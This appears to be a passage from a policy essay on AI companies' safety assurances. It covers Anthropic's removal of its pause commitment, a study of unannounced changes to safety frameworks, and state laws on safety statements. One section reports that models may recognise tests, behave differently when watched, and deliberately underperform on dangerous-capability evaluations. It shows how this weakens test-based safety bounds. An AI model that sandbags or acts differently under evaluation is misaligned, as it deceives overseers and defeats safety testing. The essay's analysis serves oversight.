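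Safety tests can also stop being informative. In its August report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research and development at "low", but according to ai.rud.is the company was less sure of this because its models now scored too well on its best tests for them to measure further progress. The rating needed review by November, when METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy.

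The International AI Safety Report of 2026, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Anthropic accepts that its models may do this more often than researchers can detect. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for example to improve its chances of release.

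Safety tests can provide much less evidence if the model recognises them. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent and realistic tests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour at 1 in 1,000. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those because it knows it is being watched, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. Over 10 million tasks, that allows up to 100,000 bad outcomes instead of 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the results give no bound. The developer does not know how many tests the model recognised, so it does not know which bound to publish.

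A review every six months would have been frequent for beef. Anthropic now plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, but several new models can appear in that time. Claims that an AI system is safe probably need to expire automatically, both on a fixed date and whenever the model, its tools or its users change.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once made the reverse of a safety declaration. It promised to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

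Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so it could not make a strong public case that a model had become dangerous. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Some of the protections needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

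Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promised regular risk reports, outside reviews in some circumstances, and a public list of safety goals that it would grade itself on. It calls these goals non-binding.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop work for years, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. A promise to pause could therefore delay smaller precautions, as the choice between doing nothing and complete removal did in the simple model of reversal costs. Anthropic also made the change before it reached the higher levels, and dropping the promise once it required a pause would have looked much worse.

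Ambiguous tests are a poor reason to remove a precaution, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has more need of a safety margin. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and says that outsiders have to trust the company because it can change the policy at any time. He is also unsure how far Anthropic will try to meet its own recommendations for the industry if its rivals do not.

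The damage to Anthropic's reputation lasted until at least late in the year. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories also accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI, so the dropped promise accounts for only part of their anger. Investors do not seem to have minded the decision, and some may have preferred a company that had not promised to stop. Anthropic went on to raise $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

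In this case, the difficulty of reversing a public position favored a precaution instead of obstructing one, but it was not enough to prevent the reversal. Anthropic's critics might now reasonably give less weight to its next promise.

### Changes that companies do not announce

A company avoids most of the penalty for reversing itself if nobody notices the change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this might happen with AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. He collected 43 versions from twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. He then checked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about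 each change.

For eight of the pairs, the developer had published an account. They contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What had changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only which commitment or kind of commitment had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

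Excluding entirely new commitments, 230 of the 306 material changes across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to properly identify 70% of these changes in their accounts, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Anthropic's February revision contained 86 material changes, and the company's account of the revision left 58 of them partly or wholly unidentified. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its promises but did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds, which had given a doubling as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" research. The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but without the number,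 it is harder for outsiders to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide these changes. People who write a summary may describe only the parts they worked on or are proud of. The figures depend on judgement. An AI model did the first round of coding under his instructions, he settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the documents independently. Two other AI models coded a sample of fifty commitments and found somewhat lower rates of unannounced change. They disagreed with him mostly about whether an account had described a change fully or only partly. There is no similar study of other industries, so nobody can say whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

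Publishing a marked-up copy of each revision is a simple remedy. When Anthropic did this for a later revision, the copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted two of them in part or entirely.

### The law on safety statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

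New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws could be weakened because, according to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

A ban on misleading statements should discourage a company from calling a model perfectly safe when its own tests suggest otherwise. It is less effective against an assurance that was reasonable when made but later became outdated. A company might worry that correcting such an assurance would look like admitting a violation, much as manufacturers worry that a new warning will be used against them in court. The exemption for good faith reduces that risk, since an honest mistake that was reasonable at the time is not a violation.

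The duty to justify changes also has a gap, because a developer can explain in general terms why it revised its framework without listing what it changed. The European Union's code of practice for AI models goes further and calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed, but Zhu thinks a general summary would satisfy that as well. He found no sign that California's law had made developers more open. The share of changes that they failed to identify properly was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. Zhu wants the law to require a full list of changes.

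A law that holds companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared what OpenAI's framework seems to promise with what it permits. They found that the framework prioritizes testing for only a few kinds of risk and lets the chief executive reject the safety advisers' recommendations. OpenAI could release a model against that advice and still comply with the framework.

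### Whether a declaration has blocked an AI precaution

Nobody has yet produced an AI equivalent of the MAFF minutes on recovered meat or Tom Sackville's letter about hepatitis C, which show officials worrying that a new measure would undermine their public position. For AI, the public record shows that companies have added safeguards against dangers they only suspected and raised their own risk ratings, and that a president who had called the danger a hoax later accepted the idea of guardrails. It also shows a company dropping a promised precaution, but for reasons unrelated to an earlier claim of safety.

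The lack of known cases at AI companies is weak evidence that the problem does not exist. The MAFF papers became public only through an inquiry, more than ten years after the earliest events they describe. AI companies' internal papers are mostly secret, and METR's reviewers have had to omit some evidence from their public reports. If a manager had rejected a cheap safeguard last year because it would embarrass the company, outsiders would probably not know.

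The comparison with beef and reactors is also imperfect. British beef was much the same product in 1996 as in 1986, so every new control cast doubt on the earlier assurances. An AI company can say that its new model needs more protection because it is more capable, without implying that the old one was unsafe. That should make precautions much easier to introduce. This advantage is smaller if the danger turns out to have been present in models that millions of people already use.

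AI companies also have less to lose by admitting danger. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, whereas a butcher gains nothing from warning that meat may be deadly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in a September 2026 essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. TEPCO's managers would probably not have said the same about nuclear power. But this motive applies mainly to dramatic future dangers. It gives a company no reason to admit that its current product gives bad medical advice or leaks private data, so a flat assurance seems most likely to cause trouble on those subjects.

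Some AI precautions are also easier to carry out than the offal ban was. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch on a classifier for every user at once, while the ban depended on workers in hundreds of slaughterhouses. But a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. An early assurance that a downloadable model is safe therefore needs stronger evidence than the same assurance about a model the developer can still change or withdraw.

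The analogy is strongest where one body both promotes a product and judges its safety, as MAFF did with beef. AI companies assess the risks of products that earn them billions, and the Trump administration would have to regulate a technology in which it wants the United States to beat China. Either could refuse a cheap safeguard to protect those interests, even if it had never called AI safe.
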